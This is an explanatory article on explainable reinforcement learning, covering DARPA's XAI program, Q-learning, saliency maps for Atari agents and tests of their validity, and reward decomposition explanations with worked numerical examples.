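# Explaining reinforcement learning agents and autonomous systems to human users

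## Trained agents and what DARPA asked them to explain

Explainable reinforcement learning is artificial intelligence research on making the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and picks an action. Agents play video games, fly simulated drones and steer cars. They learn by trial and error which actions lead to good results, so nobody writes down the rules they follow. The rules are spread across the weights of a neural network, and an engineer who inspects the network won't find a statement of why the agent turned left.

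DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a program on explainable AI (XAI) from 2017 to 2021. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), written by psychologists who worked in the program, calls it a major impetus for the field. One of the program's two problem areas was autonomy, which in practice meant agents trained by reinforcement learning.

### How a trained agent picks its actions

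*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses the standard formal description of a reinforcement learning problem, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. A state is the information that describes the situation at one moment, such as the pixels of a game screen or the position and altitude of a drone. At each time step the agent takes an action, reaches a new state and receives a reward, which is a number. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Some policies assign one action to each state, and others assign a probability to every action. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more total reward over the whole run.

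Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by one more factor of γ for each step of delay. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total future reward, discounted in this way, that follows from taking that action and then keeping to its policy. Suppose γ is 0.9, and a delivery drone can either drop its package at a nearby camp for 5 points now or carry it over a ridge for 10 points two steps later:

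- Drop the package now: Q = 5
- Cross the ridge: Q = 0 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.9² × 10) = 8.1
- 8.1 is larger than 5, so the agent crosses the ridge.

With γ at 0.5 the ridge would be worth only 2.5, and the same drone would stop at the camp.

An untrained agent knows none of these numbers. In Q-learning, a common training method, it starts from rough estimates and corrects them after every step by the rule

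Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s is the state, a the action, r the reward just received, s′ the next state, and α a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. The maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in the next state. Say the drone currently puts the ridge at 6. It takes the first step, receives nothing, and reaches a state whose best action it values at 9. The bracket comes to 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1, and with α at 0.1 the estimate rises from 6 to 6.21. After enough such corrections it settles near 8.1.

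When there are too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. The deep Q-network, or DQN, uses this approach and learned to play Atari games from the screen. Other algorithms train a network to output the policy itself, sometimes with a second output that estimates future reward.

A person in charge of the drone could read the two Q-values off the network and learn only that the drone chose the action with the higher value, 8.1 rather than 5. Because 8.1 is a sum of expected points, it does not show whether those points come from a delivery or an avoided crash, when they are due, or which feature of the terrain led the network to predict them.

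### Explaining a run of decisions

Much of the work on explainable AI began with classifiers, programs that take one input and return one label. DARPA's usual example was a photograph of a cat, with the explanation that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws. The user can check this explanation against the photograph, which contains everything relevant to the answer.

An agent's decision is harder to explain, partly because its effects are delayed. The drone's first step toward the ridge earns no reward, so someone who sees only that step has no reason to think it was a good one. The agent's choices also determine what it sees next. Once the drone has crossed the ridge, it never meets the conditions near the camp, so an answer to "why not the camp?" has to describe events that did not happen. The agent's goal is also a number, which may not match any purpose a person would name. *Objective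 Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) illustrates this with a small game world in which a soldier guards farmers against skeletons. Researchers can change the reward function so that the soldier learns to protect a villager, only to kill skeletons, or to die as soon as possible. Soldiers trained for the first two goals could behave much the same for a few moves.

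Explanations are usually divided into local ones, which account for one decision, and global ones, which describe behaviour across many situations. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* summarises the two as "Why it did that" and "How it works", and describes the split as convenient but seductive. People usually explain how a complex system works by using particular cases, and an account of one case also hints at how the whole system works. Explanations of agents also need a category between these two. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers into three groups by what they explain: a single action, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or the policy as a whole. Explaining sequences matters because agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. Gyevnar and Towers point out that someone who reviewed those actions one at a time could read hundreds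 of correct local explanations and still not understand what the agent was trying to do.

### The autonomy challenge

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016 and briefed prospective bidders the next day. The call set out two problem areas: data analytics, where an intelligence analyst has to decide which of a classifier's recommendations deserve attention, and autonomy, where an operator has to decide what to leave to a machine.

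The program manager, David Gunning, described the autonomy case in his briefing slides (Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). An agent learns to carry out missions with a simulated drone through reinforcement learning. Gunning suggested using ArduPilot's simulator, in which autopilot software flies a simulated aircraft. An operator directs the agent through a series of missions, and the system then explains its behaviour in an after-action review, the military practice of going back over a finished operation. The operator then decides which future tasks to delegate.

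DARPA had in mind test pilots and test operators, whose job is to find out how and when a new system should be used, often in conditions that differ from the original specification and on missions its designers never anticipated. The agency wanted explanations of the high-level decisions these users have to manage, and had little interest in low-level motor control. Researchers could test an explanation by checking whether the operator then delegated the missions the drone could fly and no others.

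Explaining after the event was also a practical choice. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues built one of the program's systems around this kind of review because they judged their agents too complex to explain in real time (*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, 2021).

DARPA funded eleven development teams (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, 2019). Five worked only on data analytics. Oregon State University, the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) and Carnegie Mellon University worked only on autonomy, while the University of California, Berkeley, Charles River Analytics and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) worked on both. The table compares the test worlds in Gunning's 2017 program update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, with those that Gunning and Aha listed in 2019.

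| Lead team | Areas | Test worlds for autonomy, November 2017 | Test worlds for autonomy, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon State | Autonomy | Strategy games on a custom engine; possibly StarCraft | Strategy games on a custom engine; StarCraft II |
| PARC | Autonomy | ArduPilot drone simulation | ArduPilot drone simulation |
| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | OpenAI Gym (a collection of practice environments), the electrical grid, service robots, educational software | The same, with Atari games and a driving simulation |
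| Berkeley | Both | ArduPilot and OpenAI Gym | Driving data and a driving simulator; StarCraft II |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Minecraft, StarCraft | The Atari game Amidar; StarCraft II |
| UCLA | Both | Humanoid robot in virtual reality | Robot doing daily tasks in virtual reality; driving in the engine of Grand Theft Auto V |

By 2019 only PARC still listed the drone simulator from the briefing. According to *Explaining autonomous drones*, its system had users decide which of two AI-controlled drones was better for each mission. Much of the other work had moved to games. Druce and colleagues, the Charles River team, report that they spent a week playing 1980s video games and rated each on whether it was playable and strategically interesting. They chose Amidar, in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies, and which existing algorithms already played well. They then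 moved on to StarCraft II, a war game, because a person could play it alongside an agent and custom maps let them set the difficulty.

### The common tests that never came

DARPA's call asked for test problems general enough for several approaches, so that the program would not end up with a "unique, tailored problem for each research project". Teams could choose their own problems in the 18-month first phase. In the 30-month second phase, the government's evaluator was to give them common problems. Each team would train an agent in the same domain and add its explanation interface, and users would then work with the combined system. The evaluator would measure how well the agent performed and how much the explanations helped, and would run existing machine learning methods with a basic interface as a baseline.

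The plan for common problems was still in place in November 2017, when Gunning's update listed StarCraft II, a smaller strategy game called MiniRTS, ArduPilot and a driving simulator as candidates. By 2019 the wording was less specific, and Gunning and Aha wrote of second-phase problems "selected by the system developers and the XAI evaluator". *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), confirms that the teams worked in a variety of domains instead of on the common problems.

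This is the main reason the results are so hard to compare. If one team's explanations raise users' scores more than another's, the cause may as easily be a simpler agent, an easier game, a longer session or more experienced participants as the explanations themselves. The teams did share a template from the evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory. For the first phase, it called for users to work with the system with no explanations, partial explanations and full explanations, and also with a conventional system that offered none. Comparisons within a single study can therefore still be sound.

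Common tests might not have gone well, because every method could have failed on a shared problem pitched at the wrong level. Druce and colleagues had limited success with their first StarCraft II scenario because it required a very sophisticated agent, and they could not cover such an agent's behaviour in the hour or so that a participant with no background in AI would spend with the explanations. They concluded that the complexity of the agent and its world, the time available and the user's background have to be weighed together.

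Some of the best-known explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, came from outside the program. LIME alters an input many times, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. It had already been published when DARPA issued its call, and DARPA cited it as an example to build on. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the input features. Both began as methods for explaining classifiers, and researchers later applied them to agents. Some methods designed for agents also came from outside the program. Researchers in Israel developed HIGHLIGHTS, which picks out revealing moments of play, and a group in Australia developed action influence models, which explain moves in StarCraft II by cause and effect.

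### What the studies measured

The program needed a way to tell whether an explanation had helped. A team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition proposed a simple model in which the system produces an explanation, the user receives it, the user understands it, and performance improves. Researchers can measure something at each step after the first. Members of the team later called this a "spoon feeding" model because it neglects the work people do to make sense of a system for themselves, but the program's measures follow it closely.

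Satisfaction is the user's rating of how complete, useful and accurate an explanation seems. Researchers can collect it easily with a questionnaire. Gyevnar and Towers object that many papers treat a high rating as proof that an explanation works, although ratings measure users' opinions.

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how the agent works. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they ask people to describe the agent, list its strengths and weaknesses, or predict its behavior. In a prediction task, the participant sees a state, says what the agent will do next, and is scored against what it does. Gunning and Aha count prediction in new situations as part of the mental model, and it is the part with the clearest right answer. But if an agent nearly always moves forward, people can easily predict its actions without understanding it. The explanation being tested also must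 not mention the next action, which rules out some natural explanations. Gyevnar and Towers describe two variants. In goal prediction, researchers train several agents on different reward functions, and participants identify which goal an agent is pursuing. Sub-goal prediction covers the next few actions, though researchers have no agreed way to establish what an agent's sub-goal is.

Task performance is how well the user does the job the system is meant to support, such as completing missions or winning points with an agent as a partner. It is the measure closest to what DARPA ultimately wanted, but also the easiest to confound, because a strong agent can raise the score of a user who doesn't understand it at all.

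Appropriate trust means relying on the agent where it is competent and not otherwise. A study can measure this only if the agent does some things well and others badly, because with a faultless agent the most credulous user would do best. Druce and colleagues therefore let participants choose whether to use an agent that helped in some situations and did harm in others. DARPA's first list ended with correctability, the user's ability to find and fix the agent's errors, but marked it as extra credit because it was beyond most machine learning of the time. The measures may disagree, so it matters which of them a study reports.

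Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides from July 2021, reports that about 12,700 people took part in user studies across the whole program. About 10,800 of them, or 85%, were unsupervised, meaning that they guided themselves through the experiment with no researcher watching, typically on a paid online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers guided the other 1,900 or so, in person or by video call. Unsupervised studies make large samples affordable, but nobody is there to notice if a participant clicks past the explanation. The total also covers both problem areas, so it includes people who judged image classifiers and never saw an agent act.

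Turek lists among the program's main findings that users prefer systems that explain their decisions over systems that only deliver them. He also reports that explanations improve task performance only when the task is hard enough for the explanation to help, and that the effort of interpreting them can make performance worse.

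## Saliency maps of Atari agents

A saliency map is a picture of an agent's input in which colour marks the parts that most affect the agent's output. It seems to take less effort to interpret than any other explanation in use. Researchers first made such maps for image classifiers and then for agents that play games from the screen image. According to Saulières, most saliency experiments in reinforcement learning used Atari games. These games are simple enough for a viewer to recognise every object under the colour, which made the maps attractive but also made it easy to read a strategy into them.

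### Blurring the screen patch by patch

The best-known method comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018), by the Oregon State team in DARPA's program. The team trained agents with A3C, an algorithm whose network outputs a policy, as a raw score for each action, and an estimate of the current state's value. The method produces one saliency map for the policy and another for the value estimate.

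The procedure for one frame of the game is:

1. Feed the frame to the network and record the action scores and the value estimate.
2. Blur a small patch around one point, leaving the rest of the frame and all earlier frames as they were.
3. Run the network again and measure how far each output has moved.
4. Restore the patch, move five pixels along, and repeat until the patches cover the screen.
5. Stretch the resulting grid of numbers to the size of the screen and lay it over the picture, with the policy map in blue and the value map in red.

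The network receives an 80 by 80 pixel version of the screen, so one pair of maps takes about 256 reruns. The blurred frame I′ comes from the formula

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where I is the original frame, A is a copy with blur all over, and M is a mask that holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask peaks at the centre of the patch and falls away in a bell curve with a standard deviation of five pixels, so the blur has no visible edge. Covering the patch with a gray square would be simpler, but a square adds a colour and edges of its own, and the network may react to those.

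The saliency of the patch is then

S(policy) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

S(value) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

where π is the list of action scores, V is the value estimate, and ‖ ‖² stands for the sum of the squared changes.

Take an invented frame from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and centre the patch near the ball. Say one pixel of the ball has a brightness of 0.8 in the original and 0.3 in the blurred copy, and the mask there is 0.6. Its new brightness is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.5. With every pixel treated in this way, the network runs again:

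| | Left | Stay | Right | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Ball blurred | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Size of change | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

- Policy saliency: ½ × (0.16 + 0.04 + 4.00) = 2.1
- Value saliency: ½ × 1.0 = 0.5

If blurring a patch of empty background changes only the score for "right", by 0.1, the patch's policy saliency is 0.005. The ball therefore shows up bright blue with some red, and the background stays dark. Because the changes are squared, the map doesn't show whether the blur raised or lowered an action's score. The sum also covers every action, including those the agent did not take, and later critics objected to this.

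The policy and value maps often highlight different parts of the screen. In Space Invaders, the policy map first marked one alien. The ship then fired at it, and the value map marked the same alien just before the points arrived. Greydanus and colleagues had been unsure whether the agent was only spraying shots at dense clusters, and they took this as a sign that it aimed at individual targets.

Gradient saliency, the older method, uses calculus instead of reruns. It takes the derivative of an output, such as the Q-value of the chosen action, with respect to each pixel:

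w = ∂Q(s, a) / ∂s

A pixel scores high if a tiny change in its brightness would move the Q-value a lot. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map, so the method is fast. However, these tiny changes may not match anything that could happen on the screen, and the maps tend to look like scattered noise.

Object saliency works with whole objects. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, find each object by sliding a small template picture across the screen. They then paint over one object in the background colour and compare the Q-values:

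w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

If the Q-value of moving right is 20 with a ghost in view and 26 with the ghost painted out, the ghost's score is −6. The sign shows whether an object raises or lowers the expected reward, which the blur method can't do. But someone has to supply the templates.

### The agent that read hint pixels

The maps changed how Greydanus and colleagues understood agents that played well. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they believed that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. The maps indicated, however, that while the ball approached, the policy depended on little besides the agent's own paddle, and hardly even on the ball. They concluded that the agent was running through a precise series of moves that worked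 because the opponent always behaved the same way.

That is plausible, but the map alone can't establish it. The blur did not alter the network's memory of earlier frames, so the policy could have received information about the ball from that memory.

To check the maps against a known answer, the researchers built agents that cheat. They took a strong expert agent and wrote its most probable action into a few pixels at the top of each frame. One agent learned to copy the expert's moves with these hints on the screen. A control agent had the same training, but its hint pixels held random values, so it had to use the game itself. Both agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The maps clearly showed which was which in all three games the researchers tried.

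The team then showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of a cheating agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Each time, the students said which agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Cheating agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

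The improvement amounts to seven of the 31 students. Every student saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so a second look may account for some of the change. The students' comments suggest that the maps caused most of it, since those who switched generally explained that the other agent attended to "the green dots". Before seeing the maps, 67.7% thought the cheating agent relied mainly on the ball, and afterwards the same share named the hint pixels.

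This was also an easy case, because the hint pixels sat apart from the game and should not have affected play. A viewer only had to notice colour over them. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, where they had added the hint pixels themselves and so knew the answer in advance.

### Predicting Pac-Man and solving chess puzzles

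A viewer can spot that an agent is cheating without being able to predict its next action. Iyer and colleagues tested whether 40 participants at the University of Pittsburgh could predict what an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man would do next.

The first test was whether people could read object maps at all. Participants watched a five-second clip, looked at three frames of an object map, and said whether the map came from that clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so people were still learning to read the maps.

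In the prediction task, each clip stopped where Pac-Man had to choose a direction. Half the participants then saw three screenshots of the last moments, and the other half saw the object maps for the same frames. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, but the difference was not significant.

The map group did as well as the others even though they had no screenshots and so couldn't see the walls or tell which object was which. This suggests that the maps contained some useful information. The study can't show how people would do with both maps and screenshots.

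The averages also hide large differences between clips. In one, Pac-Man could turn left toward a cherry or continue down toward ordinary pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, as a person might. In the map group, 60% correctly expected it to continue down, because the map marked the pellets as important. The screenshot group did significantly better on another clip. A map seems most likely to help where the agent's priorities differ from a human player's, but a user can't know in advance when that is.

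Two years after the first blur maps, a study with chess players found that some maps do harm. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, argued that the earlier methods highlight too much. In one of their chess positions, removing the white queen makes nearly every move worse, so both the Greydanus and the Iyer formulas mark the queen as important, although it plays no part in the tactic behind the chosen move. Their own method, SARFA, gives a piece a high score only if removing it hurts the chosen move in particular and leaves the ranking of the other moves alone:

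S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1 / (1 + D)

Δp is the drop in the chosen move's probability, where the probabilities are computed from the Q-values of all moves. D measures how much the probabilities of the other moves shift relative to one another. Suppose removing a knight gives Δp = 0.4 and D = 0.25. Then K is 0.8 and the knight scores about 0.53. If D were 9, K would fall to 0.1 and the score to 0.16. For the queen, Δp is close to zero, so the score is too.

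Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 good club players. The saliency maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

| | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA map | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus map | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer map | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players did worse with either of the older maps than with no map at all. The paper's text describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than none, but this is inconsistent with its own figures. The players who were reportedly confused by the Greydanus maps had several unrelated pieces highlighted in front of them. But the study measured how well people solved puzzles, and a map of the pieces behind a strong program's move is a hint to the solution that a player can use without learning anything about how the program plays. Other researchers showed saliency maps together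 with a second kind of explanation, such as summaries of an agent's play or the reward bars tested in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019).

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Meanwhile, researchers were using saliency maps as evidence. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that rested on these maps. All 46 relied on reading a bright region as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also used it to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three had any further experimental evidence, and none of those three were among the eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues' paper, which included the ones about Pong and Space Invaders.

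Some claims would be hard to test. One paper on the submarine game Seaquest reported that the agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this. One of the three supported claims shows how a test can work. Researchers suspected from their maps that a Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet right beside its usual route. The agent stayed on the route and left the pellet uneaten.

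Researchers still read saliency maps this way. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) interprets saliency on an aircraft's target as reflecting the agent's "precision and intent", and the pattern in one phase of flight as reflecting its confidence. But a saliency map measures how sensitive an output is to an input, so claims about intent or confidence need separate evidence.

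Atrey and colleagues wanted to test claims by changing the game and seeing how the agent and its maps responded. The standard Atari emulator doesn't let researchers edit a game and then resume play. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, had rewritten Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that a researcher can pause at any frame, export the game's state, edit the bricks, enemies or score, and continue from there. Agents trained on the Toybox versions of Breakout and Amidar scored about as well as agents trained on the originals.

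Atrey and colleagues trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, watched the agents' saliency maps over many games, and formed three hypotheses from what they saw. They tested each hypothesis with gradient, blur and object maps.

**The Breakout tunnel.** Strong Breakout agents often clear a narrow column of bricks so that the ball slips through and bounces along the top of the wall, scoring quickly. Saliency maps show a bright spot on the unfinished tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If it has, the spot should appear wherever the tunnel is. But saliency on the tunnel depended heavily on its position on the screen. When researchers slid the wall sideways, the spot weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the left, but the original saliency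 pattern still did not reappear.

Tosch and colleagues had tested the same idea using only the agent's behaviour. For each brick, they removed every other brick in its column, so that one more hit would complete a tunnel. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have finished them quickly wherever they were. Their agent cleared one column near the centre very fast and a few bricks to the left of it somewhat more slowly, and it took about the same time on nearly all the other bricks. It hit the ball to much the same places however the bricks were arranged.

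In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. Perhaps the agent used the score to track its position in a memorised route. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, often because it died early, so the maps had correctly highlighted pixels that mattered. But the brightness of the score stayed close to its original pattern in every condition. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Someone with only the maps could not have told which change would harm the agent's performance most.

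In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to light up more, as they should if the agent had learned to spot and avoid them. But across 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object maps showed no substantial link between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency. When the researchers moved enemies closer and farther away, the correlations were practically zero, between −0.06 and 0.04. The blur maps showed a weak link in ordinary play, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32, but it largely disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies.

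These results come from two agents in two games. They don't refute what Greydanus and colleagues wrote about different agents, or prove that the maps misrepresented the networks. A Breakout network may respond to a gap at one spot on the screen, in which case the map was accurate and the mistake was to describe that spot as "a tunnel".

### Why blurring pixels is not changing the game

Producing a saliency map is already a kind of experiment, since it involves altering the input and measuring the effect. An Atari game keeps a state, which includes the position of each enemy and the remaining bricks, and draws the screen from it. The network then turns the screen into action scores. The problem is that blurring changes the picture after the game has drawn it, but doesn't change the state.

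In Amidar, blurring an enemy produces a smudge that the game would never draw. The network was not trained on anything like it, so its reaction may reveal little about how it handles enemies. Even if the output changes, the cause is ambiguous, because the blur obscures the enemy, part of the corridor and the enemy's distance from the player all at once. Moving the enemy in Toybox produces a normal screen with the enemy somewhere else. The agent can then play on for hundreds of steps, whereas blurring only measures the change in output at one instant.

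An edit to the game state can alter more than the researcher intends, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. When they slid the Breakout wall, they also changed the tunnel's position relative to the ball. They therefore also tried mirroring the wall, ball and paddle together, which preserved their relative positions. The saliency pattern did not follow the tunnel in that test either.

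### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still saw a use for saliency maps as an exploratory tool for finding hypotheses, which then need to be tested. They proposed a standard form for these hypotheses, in which each part can turn out to be wrong: an object is salient, so the agent has learned a particular representation, which leads to a particular behaviour.

Greydanus and colleagues at Oregon State used saliency maps to diagnose Ms. Pac-Man agents that played badly. The maps showed almost no response to the ghosts, which led the team to examine the reward function. It explained the agents' behavior, because being caught by a ghost earned a reward of zero and so carried no direct penalty.

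Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, make a similar case for debugging. They found plain gradient maps too noisy to be much use, but had better results with guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals back through the network. One of their Seaquest agents scored over 3,000 points, about as well as a comparable network, so they had no reason to suspect a fault. The maps showed strong but chaotic gradients in the part of the network that estimates state values, where they found two programming errors, a wrongly linked layer and a mistake in how two parts of the network joined. The users here had built the network and could inspect its code, whereas an operator without that access would have had only the odd-looking maps.

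### Checking the maps against the network

A hypothesis drawn from a saliency map is more likely to be right if the map reflects what the network computes. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared how well the maps from five methods do this, using DQN agents in four games and no human participants.

In their first test, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that depends on what the agent learned should change drastically. The Greydanus maps changed comparatively little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer most directly affects the choice of action. Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the formula's sum over all actions. When they scored only the action the agent had chosen, the maps became far more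 sensitive to the learned weights. This supported the objection Puri and colleagues had raised.

The second test started from a fully hidden screen and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the network's output for the original action should recover quickly. No method did well throughout, and the results depended on how the researchers hid the screen. One simple method makes its maps by covering patches in black. On Pac-Man, it scored 3.08 with a black starting screen, against 0.53 for random maps, but only 0.54 with a starting screen of random noise, against 0.85 for random maps. Covering patches in gray raised its score on noise to 2.98 but lowered its results on black to about the level of random maps, so each map measured sensitivity to one particular way of altering the screen.

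The best method also depended on the question. Covering patches worked best for finding what raised or lowered the Q-value as a whole, and SARFA worked best for finding what made one action better than the others. In the examples Huber and colleagues looked at, SARFA never marked the displayed score as relevant, while the other methods regularly did. A high score suggests that the game is going well, but it is little help in choosing between left and right. This may partly explain why the score was so bright in Amidar.

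Atari games may also make saliency maps look right even when the maps don't reflect the agent's network. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that the objects that matter in these games often stand out sharply against a plain background, and warns that a method may highlight them for that reason alone.

Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody has an independent account of what a trained network computes. Maier and colleagues have started to build a test case where such an account exists. They recreated the Atari console in software so that gradients can pass through every step from the game's code to the screen, and their versions match the reference emulator exactly on all 64 supported games. Researchers can now run gradient methods on a complicated program and compare the results with its known workings. So far the team has demonstrated this on the path from the joystick to the screen.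 Only the console's workings are fully known, so a method that passes this test could still fail on an agent's network.

### Attention during training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to answer Atrey's criticisms by measuring saliency maps instead of judging them by eye. They calculate the share of total saliency that falls on each object, such as the ball or the bricks. They call these shares the agent's attention and track them through training. Because they use the same frames throughout, any change in the shares has to come from the network's weights. Their main saliency method passes the output backward through the network and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it. They reproduce their key results with gradient and blur maps.

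The researchers compared Breakout agents trained with four algorithms. About 60% of the attention fell on the bricks for DQN and a close relative of it, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO, although some of the final scores were similar. If these shares reflect what the agents rely on, changing the bricks should hurt the first pair much more. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN-type agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is close to the kind of test Atrey and colleagues had asked for, because the prediction could easily have failed.

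A second experiment used a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned no reward. Agents gave most of their attention to the useful ball but kept some on the useless one. The researchers then ran 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the two. The agents mostly chose the ball that had received more attention, but sometimes played the useless one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change their preferences.

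Beylier and colleagues tested agents, not people, so it is unknown whether these figures would help a user predict an agent's behavior better. Someone also has to decide beforehand which objects to count. Relations between objects, such as distance and speed, are harder to label, so it would be hard to tell from the figures whether, for example, the Amidar agent responds to how close an enemy is.

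## Reward decomposition in a small strategy game

Reward decomposition splits an agent's expected reward into its sources, so a user can see what the agent expects to gain or lose by a choice. A saliency map shows only which parts of the screen affect that choice. Most reward functions add several kinds of reward together, and the agent normally receives only the sum. A strategy game, for instance, may give points for damage to enemies and subtract points for damage to allies. If training keeps these rewards separate, the agent learns a prediction for each, and a user can view the predictions as a bar chart.

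Researchers had previously split rewards to speed up learning or to coordinate several agents. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) turned the idea into a method of explanation. The work was done at Oregon State University and partly funded by DARPA. In this system, a programmer leaves some choices in a program open, and reinforcement learning fills them in. The programmer also labels each reward with a type. This usually takes little extra work, because anyone who writes a reward function has already thought about what should earn points.

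### One Q-value for each kind of reward

Call the set of reward types C. The reward at each step is the sum of its parts:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a), summed over every type c in C

A Q-value is an expected sum of discounted future rewards, and the terms of a sum can be regrouped. Collecting all the future rewards of type c gives a Q-value for that type alone, and the type-by-type values add up to the ordinary one:

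Q_c(s, a) = E[R_c now + γ R_c next + γ² R_c after that + …]

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. The agent still picks the action with the highest total, so its goal stays the same.

Suppose a tank has to attack either a big enemy fort or a small one, and the agent has learned these (invented) values:

| Reward type | Big fort | Small fort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
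| Damage to enemies | +60 | +25 | +35 |
| Enemies destroyed | +40 | +30 | +10 |
| Damage to friends | −50 | −20 | −30 |
| Total | 50 | 35 | +15 |

The totals show only that the agent prefers the big fort by 15 points. The bars show that it accepts much more damage to its friends in exchange for more damage to the enemy. A user who considered damage to friends twice as serious would score the big fort 0 and the small one 15, and would want the tank to choose the small one. Erwig and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. It always compares two actions, so it explains why the agent chose one over the other.

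### The smallest set of reasons that is enough

Three differences are easy to take in, but a game with a dozen reward types produces a dozen bars for every pair of actions. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. For the two forts, the calculation is:

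1. Add up the disadvantages of the big fort. There is only one, damage to friends, so the sum is 30.
2. Take the advantages in order of size until their sum exceeds 30. Damage to enemies contributes 35, which is already enough.
3. Leave out the remaining advantage, the 10 points for enemies destroyed.

The explanation is that the extra damage to enemies alone makes up for everything the tank loses by attacking the big fort.

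A second part shows why all the listed advantages are necessary. It consists of the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds the sum of the listed advantages minus the smallest one. In the example only one advantage is listed, so the remaining sum is 0 and damage to friends exceeds it. If the disadvantage were 40 instead of 30, the 35-point advantage would no longer be enough, and both advantages would be listed, with a sum of 45. Without the smaller one the sum would be 35, which is less than 40, so the extra 10 points are needed to outweigh damage to friends.

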